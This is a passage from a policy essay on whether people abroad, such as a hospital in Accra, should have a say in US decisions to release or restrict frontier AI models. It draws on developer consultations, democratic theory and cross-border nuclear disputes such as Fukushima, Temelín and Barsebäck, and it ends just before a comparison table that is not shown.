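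Anthropic didn't repeat the exercise when it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, in January 2026. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) calls it regrettable that the new text dropped the 2023 version's reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at a time when many states have little capacity or wish to regulate such systems. Anthropic does ask foreigners about other things. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for, but this left out people without access to Claude.

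OpenAI has included foreigners in work on its models' rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All had to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to at least five prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and people agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The reasoning model had been trained on human preference data, which may have raised the figure.

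Participants disagreed with the Model Spec most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned these differences into proposed changes. Internal reviewers accepted some, put off others and rejected the rest, so the exercise changed the rules only where OpenAI agreed. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI lists most of these weaknesses itself and published the data, which lets outsiders check the work.

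Meta has asked more people. In 2022 it brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants from several Western and non-Western countries. Landemore praises these forums but doesn't mention any change to a Meta product that resulted from them.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the broadest regular exercise, the Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, also from the Project, covers an eighth round, which asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share the wealth that AI creates. The organisers select participants to match the world's population. But a round of 1,000 people in 70 countries averages about 14 people per country,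 so it measures world opinion more reliably than opinion in a single country such as Ghana. The results are public and any developer could use them, but none appears to have promised to.

### Plans for a global citizens' assembly

Landemore, who helps to design citizens' assemblies, wants to go much further. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, and people would then debate it with one another online. If time allowed, countries would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would approve, change or replace the text. Landemore thinks the United Nations should convene the global assembly so that companies don't control the process.

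Relying on the companies makes the consultation fast but also causes most of its problems. The companies would be running a consultation on how to restrain themselves. Their models might also distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and sometimes more secular or individualist than any society's. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots in China, so the consultation would leave out well over a billion people living under an autocracy unless Chinese companies joined it, as Landemore invites them to.

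Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but notes that early democratic constitutions left out women and were corrected later. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because women could press the parliaments and courts that those constitutions had set up, and the AI document would create neither. Landemore compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners cite. Domestic assemblies have had more effect when someone in power agreed to act on their proposals. In Ireland, an assembly's proposals on abortion led to a constitutional change in 2018 because parliament put the question to a referendum. A Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery, presented a declaration at the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, where governments had no duty to respond to it.

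### Consent to experiments outdoors

Scientists who want to test a technology outdoors sometimes have to ask local people whether the test may happen at all, which is much closer to a question about release.

Harvard University researchers planned to fly a balloon near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021 for a project called SCoPEx. The flight would only have tested equipment, the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported. A later flight might have released a tiny amount of reflective material 20 kilometres up, to study whether dimming sunlight could cool the planet. Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola peninsula. *Dimming the midnight sun?* reports that the researchers didn't consult the Saami, who heard about the flight from an Indigenous network campaigning against such technology.

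In late February the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the project cancel the flight. It also wrote to three Swedish ministries. About a month later Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation, which would have launched the balloon, jointly called off the 2021 flight, according to the Saami Council's *Petition* (2021).

The Saami Council's objection clearly contributed, but there were other pressures. Environmental groups had signed the same letter, and the project's own advisory committee recommended a pause until the public in Sweden had been heard. The researchers also needed that launch site, though they could look for another, and the Harvard Crimson reported that they were considering a test in the United States. Harvard gave up the whole project in 2024, and the Saami Council welcomed the decision. Asking first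 can also lead to consent, as it did when Australian scientists wanted to brighten clouds near the Great Barrier Reef. The local Indigenous organisation agreed, and one of its observers took part in the experiment.

Target Malaria, an international research project, wants to reduce malaria by genetically altering the mosquitoes that carry it. Target Malaria (2025) says that the villages at its field sites in Burkina Faso agreed when asked, and that it also had permits from two national agencies and the approval of an ethics committee. According to Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, the project released about 16,000 modified male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August 2025. They were altered to have almost only male offspring, and they did not carry the gene drive that the project hopes to use one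 day to spread a change through a whole population.

The authorities told the team to stop a week later, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project nationwide. The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* notes that the government was led by the military. So an unelected government overruled villages that had agreed to a possible way of fighting malaria.

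The villages' agreement had limits too. APA News (2025) reports that a Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. Mosquitoes don't stay in one village, and a future gene drive could cross borders, so Souroukoudingan could not have consented for everyone affected. Kiruna was simpler because a refusal there only had to stop one flight. Releasing a frontier model is more like releasing a gene drive than flying a balloon, because no single community hosts the release and open weights can spread across borders.

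### Behaviour and release

None of the exercises on AI models let participants vote against releasing one. People ranked answers or suggested principles for a model that the company was going to offer anyway. This is worthwhile, particularly for foreigners who want a model that suits their language, politics and customs, though it does much less for people who need protection. A survey might persuade OpenAI to phrase a political answer differently, but the hospital in Accra needs somebody to ask whether a model that can break into its computers should go on sale yet, and with what safeguards. If the model has open weights, users can also train away whatever behaviour the public chose.

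Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a well-known ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation up to citizen control, into four levels for AI. They put input that companies collect and control on the second-lowest level, and warn of "participation-washing", which means inviting people to take part but giving them no power over the result. This criticism is a little harsh on OpenAI, which changed some rules after its survey, but it fits any developer that presents a survey about AI behaviour as public approval of a launch.

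Better redress wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel asks Anthropic to give Claude's users, and others the model affects, clear rules, explanations and a way to contest harmful results. People would mostly use these rights after a release, which is usually too late to protect them. Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, also recommends independent oversight but admits that the Board's own powers are "sharply limited".

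Ordinary people could have a say in whether a model is released without reading classified test results. An assembly could decide in advance how much risk to outsiders is acceptable, which abilities should rule out releasing a model's weights, and whether hospitals abroad should get a protective model before commercial customers. Landemore's question about what AI should never do is a start. Somebody would then have to check each new model against the assembly's decisions and hold it back if it failed, and no developer or home government has agreed to do that.

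People living near a proposed data centre are in a stronger position. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says companies often consult such communities without sharing any power. It recommends enforceable agreements covering issues such as the environment and local jobs, but notes that communities differ greatly in their power to get them. Like the Saami at Kiruna, these residents live where somebody else wants to build or launch something. An agreement could protect their water supply, but it would not normally cover where the company sells the models it runs there.

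## Do people outside a country have a claim to a say in its decisions?

The case for surveying foreigners, giving their delegates seats and hearing them in American courts depends on the idea that outsiders have some claim on the people who decide. Someone who thinks a government owes foreigners only ordinary decency will see each measure as a favour. Political theorists have argued for decades about whether outsiders have such a claim, mostly in relation to borders, pollution and trade.

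The hospital in Accra could want protection from one model and access to another. An American developer might, with its government's support, release a model that makes it easier for criminals to break into the hospital's computers. The hospital might also want a model that could find security flaws in its software before criminals do, but the US government might let only approved partners use it. Ghana has no frontier developer, so it can't supply its own model in either case.

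### Everyone whose interests are at stake

The broadest answer is the all-affected principle. In the version that the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave in 1970, everyone whom a government's decisions affect has "the right to participate in that government". The political theorist Robert Goodin showed in 2007 how far this goes:

1. Democracy gives people a share in decisions because decisions affect their interests, so everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a share in it.
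2. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and that depends on who the voters are. Nobody can pick the voters by waiting to see whom the decision affects.
3. The voters must therefore include everyone whom any of the possible choices might affect.
4. Almost any decision by a state might affect almost anybody.
5. So almost everybody should have a vote on almost everything.

David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, writes in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020) that philosophers who reach this conclusion immediately concede that nobody could put it into practice. Even if somebody could, a vote might do the hospital little good, because billions of people want a cheap and capable model and few of them run a hospital on old software. Miller points out that a newly included minority may lose the vote, or provoke the majority into hardening its position.

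Archon Fung's more manageable version of the principle would give people influence over organisations whose actions "regularly or deeply affect their interests". Destroying a hospital's patient records would surely count as a deep effect. His version also covers organisations other than states, so the hospital could claim some influence over the developer as well as the US government.

Others doubt that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a say in it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, observe that this standard would give anyone who buys petrol a right to join the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. Miller gives the example of a committee choosing between job applicants. The applicants have the most at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. They can only demand that it judge them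 fairly.

The job comparison doesn't fit the first case very well, because an applicant hopes for something nobody owes them, while the hospital wants to keep the records it already has. The comparison fits the second case much better, because there the hospital is an applicant.

### People whom a government makes obey

A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom a government can make obey. Dahl's 1989 wording covers "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association", and theorists call it the all-subjected principle. Miller gives the reasoning behind it:

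1. A government that enforces a whole body of law on people shapes their lives, by opening some options to them and closing others.
2. People who live under such power without a say in it risk domination.
3. Being able to speak and vote on the rules gives them some protection, though never complete protection.
4. So everyone subject to a government's laws should have a say in making them.

This principle would have given a vote to the Marshall Islanders, whom the United States governed while it tested bombs on their islands. It gives the hospital in Accra no say, because American law doesn't order the hospital to do anything and the people breaking into its computers are criminals rather than American officials.

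Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University in Montreal, argued in 2008 that some foreigners have a claim because states coerce them:

1. Coercion invades people's autonomy, so a democratic state may coerce people only under rules that it has justified to them, through political processes in which they can take part.
2. A state's border controls use force and threats against foreigners as well as citizens.
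3. So border controls are democratically legitimate only if foreigners can take part in making the border laws.

Abizadeh calls this the "democratic borders thesis" in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion*. The argument does not depend on how much the foreigners suffer. It gives the hospital no claim to a say in the release, because a government does not coerce anyone by allowing a sale.

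Critics dispute both of Abizadeh's premises. Miller's reply, *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), distinguishes coercion from prevention. It argues that closing one option to people restricts their freedom but needn't undermine their autonomy, so it doesn't entitle them to a democratic say. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* accepts that coercion can require democratic justification, but only to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to it.

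The all-subjected principle may also apply to more people than its defenders expect. Goodin pointed out in 2016 that states now criminalise drug trafficking and terrorism anywhere in the world, so nearly everyone is formally subject to several states' laws. Miller answers that a law most foreigners will never encounter doesn't shape their lives. Miller thinks states "should simply stop making laws with such a wide extension" unless self-defence requires them.

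Nancy Fraser's looser test, which Benvenisti (2013) mentions in a note in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, includes everyone under a structure of governance that sets the ground rules for their interaction. If a few American agencies came to decide which models the world's hospitals could use and which ones criminals could buy, the hospital in Accra might pass Fraser's test but would still fail Dahl's.

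### Votes for a bounded people

Miller thinks that theorists who look for one principle to pick the voters start in the wrong place. They should also ask where a decision applies and which subjects a given body should decide. The answers depend on what makes a democracy work:

1. Members of a democracy should have a roughly equal chance to influence its decisions. The losers of a single vote have had little influence, so equality needs a stable group that decides many things over time.
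2. The members' interests must also overlap, or one majority will win every time.
3. A democracy needs solidarity, so that losers obey laws they dislike and winners avoid policies that others can't accept.
4. Existing states often meet these conditions. A group made up of whoever one decision happens to affect doesn't.
5. So votes usually belong to the members of existing states, and a state owes outsiders "due consideration" of their interests.

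The hospital would therefore get no vote on the release, but it could demand that the people deciding take its interests seriously. Miller accepts that outsiders should sometimes be able to put their case directly through a consultation, and in rarer cases join the deciding body, but thinks other means will usually be enough. In *Pulp Mills*, by contrast, the International Court of Justice treated consultation as something governments owe each other.

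Some evidence supports the premise about solidarity. Grant and Keohane cite surveys taken in 70 countries in the 1990s, in which only 15 per cent of people identified mainly with their continent or the world. But 47 per cent identified mainly with their locality or region, and only 38 per cent with their nation. So democracy can evidently work in a country that isn't most people's first loyalty, and the same might one day be true of larger groups.

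Miller's position allows some releases to be decided outside the home government. Miller would move decisions about a subject to another level if it keeps causing harm across borders, and thinks rules negotiated between states can be legitimate without a worldwide vote. One example could be a treaty on hacking models, in which Ghana's government would speak for the hospital, whether well or badly.

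The hospital would have no way of knowing whether an official had given its interests "due consideration", because the official could weigh them, decide against them and tell nobody.

### States as trustees of humanity

Eyal Benvenisti, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, compares sovereignty today to owning a small flat in a crowded tower block that is home to two hundred families. Nobody can move out, and what one family does affects the others. As Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, summarises the argument, it runs roughly like this:

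1. States' ordinary decisions shape the lives of foreigners, who can't take part in them in any meaningful way, either directly or through their own governments.
2. If each nation exercises self-determination only for itself, people elsewhere lose control over their own lives.
3. All people have equal moral worth, so a government has to justify treating foreigners differently.
4. The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it to itself has to explain why.
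5. Each of the last three points is a reason for states to take account of everyone their decisions may affect.
6. States may still have good reasons to put their citizens first, so the minimum duty is modest. They must weigh foreign interests, give the people affected a voice, and accommodate them where this costs the state nothing. In a catastrophe they may have to bear some cost.

The duty to hear people abroad holds even if other states don't reciprocate, though a government may take that into account. The US government couldn't refuse to hear Ghanaians merely because the Chinese government refuses to.

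This would give the hospital a hearing before the release and an account of how officials had weighed its interests, but not a veto. A warning would be little trouble for Washington, so the hospital should probably get one. A month's delay would be harder to get. An administration that cites competition with China could call almost any request too burdensome, and the duty to accommodate would then require officials only to listen. If a model could shut down many hospitals at once, the catastrophe exception might apply, though officials would be the ones judging whether it did.

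The word "trustee" has a bad history, and Benvenisti acknowledges that states have often invoked humanity to disguise colonial rule. He answers that his kind of trusteeship gives foreigners a say in a state's decisions without letting the state interfere in theirs. That distinguishes it from the American trusteeship over the Marshall Islands, though the United States tested nuclear weapons there despite its written duties as trustee.

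The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports several parts of his theory, including its rejection of the idea that a state is responsible only to its own people. But the court was discussing fairness between generations, and a duty to hear from a Ghanaian hospital about software would go far beyond that.

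### Answering to outsiders without an election

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, starts from abuse of power and not from rights to take part. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, takes accountability to need two things: information about what powerful people are doing, and some way to make them pay for it. Courts and markets can supply both without an election. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, then separates internal accountability, to the people who gave an organisation its power, from external accountability, to the people its actions affect. The World Bank answers to the rich governments that fund it, and Keohane thinks it should perhaps answer to poor farmers too. The argument can be set out like this:

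1. Powerful organisations will abuse their power unless somebody can hold them to account.
2. Companies answer to shareholders and governments to voters, but both can do great harm to people who are neither.
3. A world election would need a political structure to define who may vote and a public that shares a sense of common destiny. The world has neither.
4. So people should build up the other ways in which outsiders can question the powerful and impose costs on them.

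External accountability requires less than a vote, but in one respect it requires more than Benvenisti does. The hospital should be able to impose consequences on a government that ignores it, whereas a government could satisfy a duty to hear the hospital and still ignore it freely.

Like redress, this would mostly come too late to save the hospital's records, though it might lead to incident reports and perhaps compensation. Grant and Keohane stress that accountability always works after the fact, as impeachment does, but add that fear of a penalty may deter abuses.

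Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that already operate. Three of them are available only to people in an organisation's chain of command, its supervisors or its funders, and the hospital is none of these to an AI developer. A lawsuit in California would be unlikely to succeed. The hospital isn't a customer, so it can't take its business elsewhere, although other customers might. The remaining two are criticism from the developer's peers, which foreign testing institutes could supply, and damage to its reputation, which journalists could cause.

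Keohane admits that this is weak against a superpower, since the strongest states "seem virtually immune from accountability if they refuse to accept it". The hope is that criticism from abroad strengthens a democratic government's opponents at home. Foreigners could expect less from it in China, where people have far less room to oppose the government openly.

### When the hospital can't get the model

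The US government might also refuse to let the hospital have the defensive model it wants. On Goodin's view, the hospital would still have a vote, one among several billion, because losing a benefit affects its interests just as an attack does.

Abizadeh's reasoning might entitle the hospital to a say in the export rules, because the government is now using the threat of legal penalties to keep foreigners away from something, much as it does at a border. The parallel is imperfect, since a border guard stops the migrant in person, while the Commerce Department sent its June letter to Anthropic and threatened no foreign user. Miller's distinction between coercion and prevention also seems stronger here than at a border, because the hospital can switch to another model more easily than a refugee can find another country. An eighteen-day cut-off would hardly count as indefinite either, though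 permanent exclusion from every frontier model might.

A theory based on coercion could therefore give the hospital a claim when it can't buy a product but not when criminals destroy its patients' records. A critic might conclude that coercion can't be the only basis for a claim. Abizadeh could reasonably reply that his argument is about when a state may use force, and that the hospital's complaint about the release is a separate question of justice.

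Miller's example of job applicants applies well to this case. A hospital competing for a limited number of places shouldn't choose the winners, but it can demand that an impartial committee choose them. The White House isn't impartial, because it decides with American interests in mind. On Miller's view, Ghana could fairly ask for published criteria and a decision that follows them.

The duties Benvenisti describes cover people whom a policy affects "either negatively or positively", so the hospital would again get a hearing and an explanation. It might also have a better chance of getting what it wants, because serving one more user costs the developer almost nothing and brings in revenue. Officials couldn't refuse on grounds of expense. They would have to argue that the model might leak or fall into the wrong hands, which is much easier to argue about some buyers than others.

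Keohane's mechanisms also apply differently here. As a would-be customer, the hospital can buy from a Chinese or French rival, so it can exert a little market pressure, which it could not do as a victim. Compensation would be less likely than in the first case because the refusal would be lawful.

### Theorists of AI

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, two political theorists in Stockholm, have done most to apply these arguments to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they object that people usually judge AI governance by its results, such as less bias or fewer disasters, and so overlook how the decisions are made. A company could release a perfectly safe system without giving the people it affects any part in the decision.

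Erman and Furendal's own standard is close to the all-affected principle. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), they argue that the people whom AI affects should decide together on the goals of governing it. That is easier to imagine than a vote on each model, because people could settle the goals once and leave officials to apply them. The hospital would then help decide how much risk to outsiders is acceptable, without a separate say on a particular launch. But Erman and Furendal admit that the ideal seems out of reach at the global level.

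Their firmest conclusion is that AI developers represent only themselves, even if they faithfully pass on their users' concerns. A "democratic agent", in their terms, decides on behalf of others because those people, or a body they elected, gave it the authority, and nobody has given AI developers that authority. Anthropic may have argued well against the June directive, but on this account it was not representing its foreign users. Companies can still be "agents of democracy" by being open and answering for what they do. The Red Cross does have delegated authority, since it monitors compliance with the laws of war under a mandate from the Geneva Conventions. States could in principle give a similar mandate to an organisation that speaks for people at risk from AI.

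Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar view of companies by asking when people accept power as rightful. Meta's Oversight Board can make moderation fairer, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over speech. Abiri wants the rules to come from a political community that people recognise as their own. This is closer to Miller's view than to Goodin's, and it leaves open which community should set the rules for a model with users in 150 countries that share no political community. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, have more confidence in binding law than in voluntary principles. In practice, binding law would require governments to sign an agreement.

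### Disagreements that facts would not settle

Some disputes would end if everyone agreed on how much a model raised the chance of an attack in Accra, how the attack would happen, and what a month's delay would cost American companies. Officials following Benvenisti would know which requests were costless. The disagreement over whether solidarity needs a shared culture or can grow from working together is also partly about facts.

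People disagree about whether having an interest at stake gives someone a right to take part or only a right to fair treatment. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) argues, about AI generally, that the answer depends on why we value democracy. Someone who values it for protecting people's interests will lean towards including everyone affected. Someone who values it as a defence against domination will focus on the people the state can force to obey, and someone who sees it as a community ruling itself will ask who belongs to that community.

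Two people could also agree that the release made the attack possible but disagree about whether the US government wronged the hospital by allowing it. The difference between doing harm and allowing it is decisive for anyone who bases the claim to a say on coercion, but irrelevant for Goodin.

Benvenisti lets states put their own citizens first but doesn't say by how much. Two officials could accept every figure in the risk assessment and still make opposite decisions about the launch if one counted harm to a Ghanaian patient at half the weight of the same harm to an American and the other counted it at a tenth.

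People also disagree about whether a hearing is worthwhile if it changes nothing. Benvenisti thinks participation has value in itself and also leads to better decisions, and some defenders of the all-affected principle say that people who lose have at least had the chance to make their demands. Others want a say only because it might protect them, so they think a hearing that never changes an AI release wastes the participants' time.

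## Does being consulted change decisions without bargaining power?

How often a hearing changes a decision is a factual question, separate from the philosophical one of whether a hearing is worth having when it changes nothing. Supporters of a duty to consult expect officials to respond to good reasons, while sceptics expect them to respond to whoever can withhold something they want. If the sceptics are right, Ghana should spend less time on comments and more on finding something to trade.

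Three nuclear disputes help test this because the foreigners in them had very different bargaining power. Austria could hold up its neighbour's entry into the EU, while Denmark had little leverage over Sweden. Over Fukushima, a very large importer of fish objected alongside some very small islands. In all three disputes, the foreigners wanted protection from nuclear technology rather than access to it.

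### The water at Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its operator, TEPCO, has had to collect contaminated water there ever since. The Japanese government has controlled TEPCO since rescuing it in 2012. By 2021 TEPCO was storing more than a million tonnes of water in about 1,000 tanks. Treatment removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In April 2021 the government announced that TEPCO would dilute the treated water and release it into the Pacific over 30 to 40 years, starting in 2023.

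Other countries therefore had more than two years' warning, but Japan had already chosen the method. In its *Statement On Japan Decision To Release Fukushima Treated Water Into Pacific*, the Pacific Islands Forum, a group of the island states, Australia and New Zealand, asked Japan to wait for more consultation and for an independent review "to the satisfaction of all our Members".

Japan offered briefings and a review. Scoop's *Pacific Forum Members Hold Third Briefing With Japan* (2021) describes closed sessions in which the islands kept raising questions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, conducted the review under terms signed in July 2021. TEPCO's *Safety review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists experts from China, South Korea, Russia and the Marshall Islands on the agency's task force. Some of the most worried countries therefore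 had a national on the task force, though these experts did not speak for their governments.

On 4 July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. TEPCO also reworked its estimate of which radioactive substances the water contained, partly in response to the reviewers' comments. But the agency did not assess whether Japan was right to prefer the sea to the alternatives, because Japan had asked for the review after making that choice.

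The Forum had meanwhile appointed five scientists of its own. One of them, Tony Hooker, thought the release safe (Islands Business, *Japan’s Fukushima wastewater plan is safe, says expert on Pacific islands panel*). In IEER's *Response of four Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel members* (2023), the other four disputed the justification for the release and Japan's account of IAEA guidance, under which the benefits of a release should outweigh the harm. They proposed using the treated water to make concrete instead.

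In January 2023 the Forum held that Japan should release no wastewater until scientists agreed, according to JURIST's *Pacific Island nations reiterate concern over Fukushima wastewater dump* (2023). By mid-July its chair, Mark Brown of the Cook Islands, had told RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that he was confident in the IAEA's findings. Vosayaco reported that a campaigner in Fiji called this a "blatant disregard" of the Forum's own panel. The release began on 24 August 2023.

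It is hard to say whether the islands were persuaded or gave in. The IAEA's evidence was good, and Brown may have believed it. But Japan is an important aid donor in the Pacific, so the islands had more to lose from a quarrel than Japan did. In July 2024 they reached a consensus with Japan at a summit in Tokyo, according to *Pacific leaders, Japan agree on Fukushima radioactive water discharge* (2024). PINA, a Pacific news agency, reported that their foreign ministers then agreed to bring the expert panel back. The leaders put that decision off for a year.

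China did have bargaining power, as the biggest foreign market for Japanese seafood. It banned all Japanese seafood on the day Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. In September 2024 the two governments announced a deal under which scientists from China and other countries would take their own samples under the IAEA's supervision, and China would gradually resume imports. In June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from all of Japan except Fukushima and nine other prefectures. That November it stopped imports again during a dispute over Taiwan, which makes it harder to tell how much the original ban was about the water.

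The sampling has continued. According to AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026), Chinese, Russian, South Korean and Swiss representatives helped to choose fish at a port in Iwaki that month, and the laboratories' results agreed with the IAEA's 2023 conclusions. Foreign participation offers some protection, because a Chinese laboratory would have good reason to publicise a bad result.

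The release continued. TEPCO started the 25th round, of about 7,800 tonnes, on 26 October 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). The first round was the same size. China's ban cost Japanese fishers a lot and led to China taking part in the sampling, but it did not reduce the amount of water scheduled for release.

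Japanese voters who objected did not stop the wastewater release either. The national fisheries federation still opposes it, and Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) quotes the federation's head as saying that lost markets have "yet to fully recover". The fishers received government support, which he calls insufficient. Nobody offered the Pacific islands similar compensation, and according to the IAEA's findings they had suffered no harm that called for it.

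### Temelín and the price of joining the EU

Austria built a nuclear power station but never switched it on, because voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. So Austrians were unhappy when the Czech Republic completed a Soviet-designed plant at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the border. The Czech state owned most of the power company. The first reactor began tests in autumn 2000, and Austrian protesters blocked border crossings.

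The Czech government wanted to join the EU, and every existing member had to agree, which gave Austria unusually strong bargaining power over its neighbour. DW reported that the Austrian government was demanding the permanent closure of the Temelín nuclear plant, and that the far-right Freedom Party, then part of the governing coalition, was threatening a veto.

Günther Verheugen, the EU commissioner for enlargement, brought the two prime ministers together at Melk in Austria in December 2000. The Czechs promised to involve Austria in certain safety reviews and to carry out an environmental assessment with Austrian input. Austria promised to prevent further blockades and, according to RFE/RL, not to block Czech membership if the Czechs dealt with the plant's safety. Austria therefore gave up most of its threat at the start in return for a role in the reviews and the assessment.

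Experts from both countries then went through the plant's weaknesses. The European Commission found that the talks had narrowed the differences on ten main issues, though some disagreements remained. In November 2001 the Czech prime minister accepted seven Austrian safety demands, including stronger inspections and better sharing of information. In return Austria let the EU close the energy chapter of the membership talks. Work at Temelín had continued during the negotiations, and *At last an agreement on Temelin*, in Nuclear Engineering International, records that the Czech regulator let the reactor's output rise from 75 to 90 per cent that same month.

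Many Austrians thought their government had settled for too little. In January 2002 nearly a million people signed a petition calling for a veto unless the plant closed. Verheugen replied that more than 80 per cent of Austrians had not signed. A veto would have angered the rest of the EU and punished ten million Czechs over one power station, so the threat was probably weaker than it looked.

Austria next tried to make the promises enforceable by having them written into a formal protocol to the Czech accession treaty, which would have brought them under the EU's Court of Justice. The EU refused, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected*, and the treaty contains only a joint declaration that both countries intend to keep to the deal. In Radio Prague's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration*, a Czech official calls keeping the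 court out "very important for us".

Austria lost its bargaining power when the Czech Republic joined the EU in May 2004, but it kept some influence. The two governments updated their agreement on exchanging nuclear safety information, with effect from June 2008, and Czech ministries had orders to keep honouring the Melk commitments. However, a joint parliamentary commission finished its work that month with some safety issues unresolved, according to the Czech government's *Parliamentary commission Temelin declares its mission completed* (2008). Its members could not agree on the legal status of the Melk and Brussels texts, which the Austrians considered binding international agreements.

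Austria wanted the plant closed but got a safer plant and more information about it, which is valuable to people who live 50 kilometres away. The Czechs could concede roughly that much without losing the power station.

### Barsebäck and the view from Copenhagen

The Barsebäck nuclear plant stood on the Swedish coast, about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen. Its two reactors started up in 1975 and 1977. The Danish government liked the idea at first because it planned to buy Swedish electricity until its own reactors were ready, as Baltic Worlds' *Nuclear power plants as memory sites* (2011) explains. Denmark put its nuclear programme on hold in 1976 and abandoned it in 1985, but Danes still faced the risk from Barsebäck, which they could see from the beach.

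Danes complained about Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant for more than twenty years. According to *Denmark* (Meyer, 2019), Danish campaigners marched on the plant with Swedish allies every year from 1976. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, they collected about 320,000 signatures asking their prime minister to demand its closure. The two countries ran a joint commission of inquiry in 1983 and 1984, and the Danish parliament passed a motion against the plant in 1986. But Denmark had no veto over anything Sweden badly wanted, so it could not trade one for the plant's closure.

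Sweden had its own reasons to close reactors. In a 1980 referendum, the winning option was a slow phase-out of nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the end date. In 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster had dropped more fallout on Sweden than on any other country outside the Soviet Union, parliament voted to close two reactors in the mid-1990s. According to Vattenfall, the state power company, the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, called the decision irrevocable. But trade unions feared for industrial jobs, climate change had become a reason to keep low-carbon power, and in 1991 parliament postponed the closures indefinitely.

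In 1997 Sweden's governing Social Democrats agreed with two smaller parties to begin the nuclear phase-out after all, starting with the Barsebäck plant. In Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (2020), the historian Arne Kaijser attributes the choice to the plant's closeness to Copenhagen and calls the plant a long-standing nuisance in relations between the Swedish and Danish governments. The first reactor closed in November 1999.

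The second reactor took longer to close. After meeting the Danish energy minister, Sweden's industry minister said he aimed to shut it by 2003, but added that "Sweden is a cold country" and that he would not risk a winter without electricity. The government then postponed the closure, and the reactor did not shut until May 2005. Compensation for the two reactors came to more than 11 billion kronor, or nearly €1.2 billion, according to *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Closing the first reactor also led Danish coal-fired power stations to burn more coal and emit more carbon dioxide, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

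The Swedish reasons explain why some reactor had to close, but not why these two did. Sweden had twelve reactors in the 1980s, and the only two it closed for political reasons in the years after the referendum were the pair opposite Copenhagen. Four others got closing dates in 2015, when their owners decided they were no longer profitable. Danish pressure probably determined which reactors closed first, but it might have achieved nothing if Swedish voters had wanted to keep them all. That success may not be permanent, since in October 2025 most local politicians at Barsebäck favoured building a new nuclear plant there, according to DK Havenergi.

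### Fifteen cases side by side

The table compares these disputes with others. Fukushima appears twice because China and the Pacific islands had such different means. In the first six rows, the foreign side had something the deciding side wanted.

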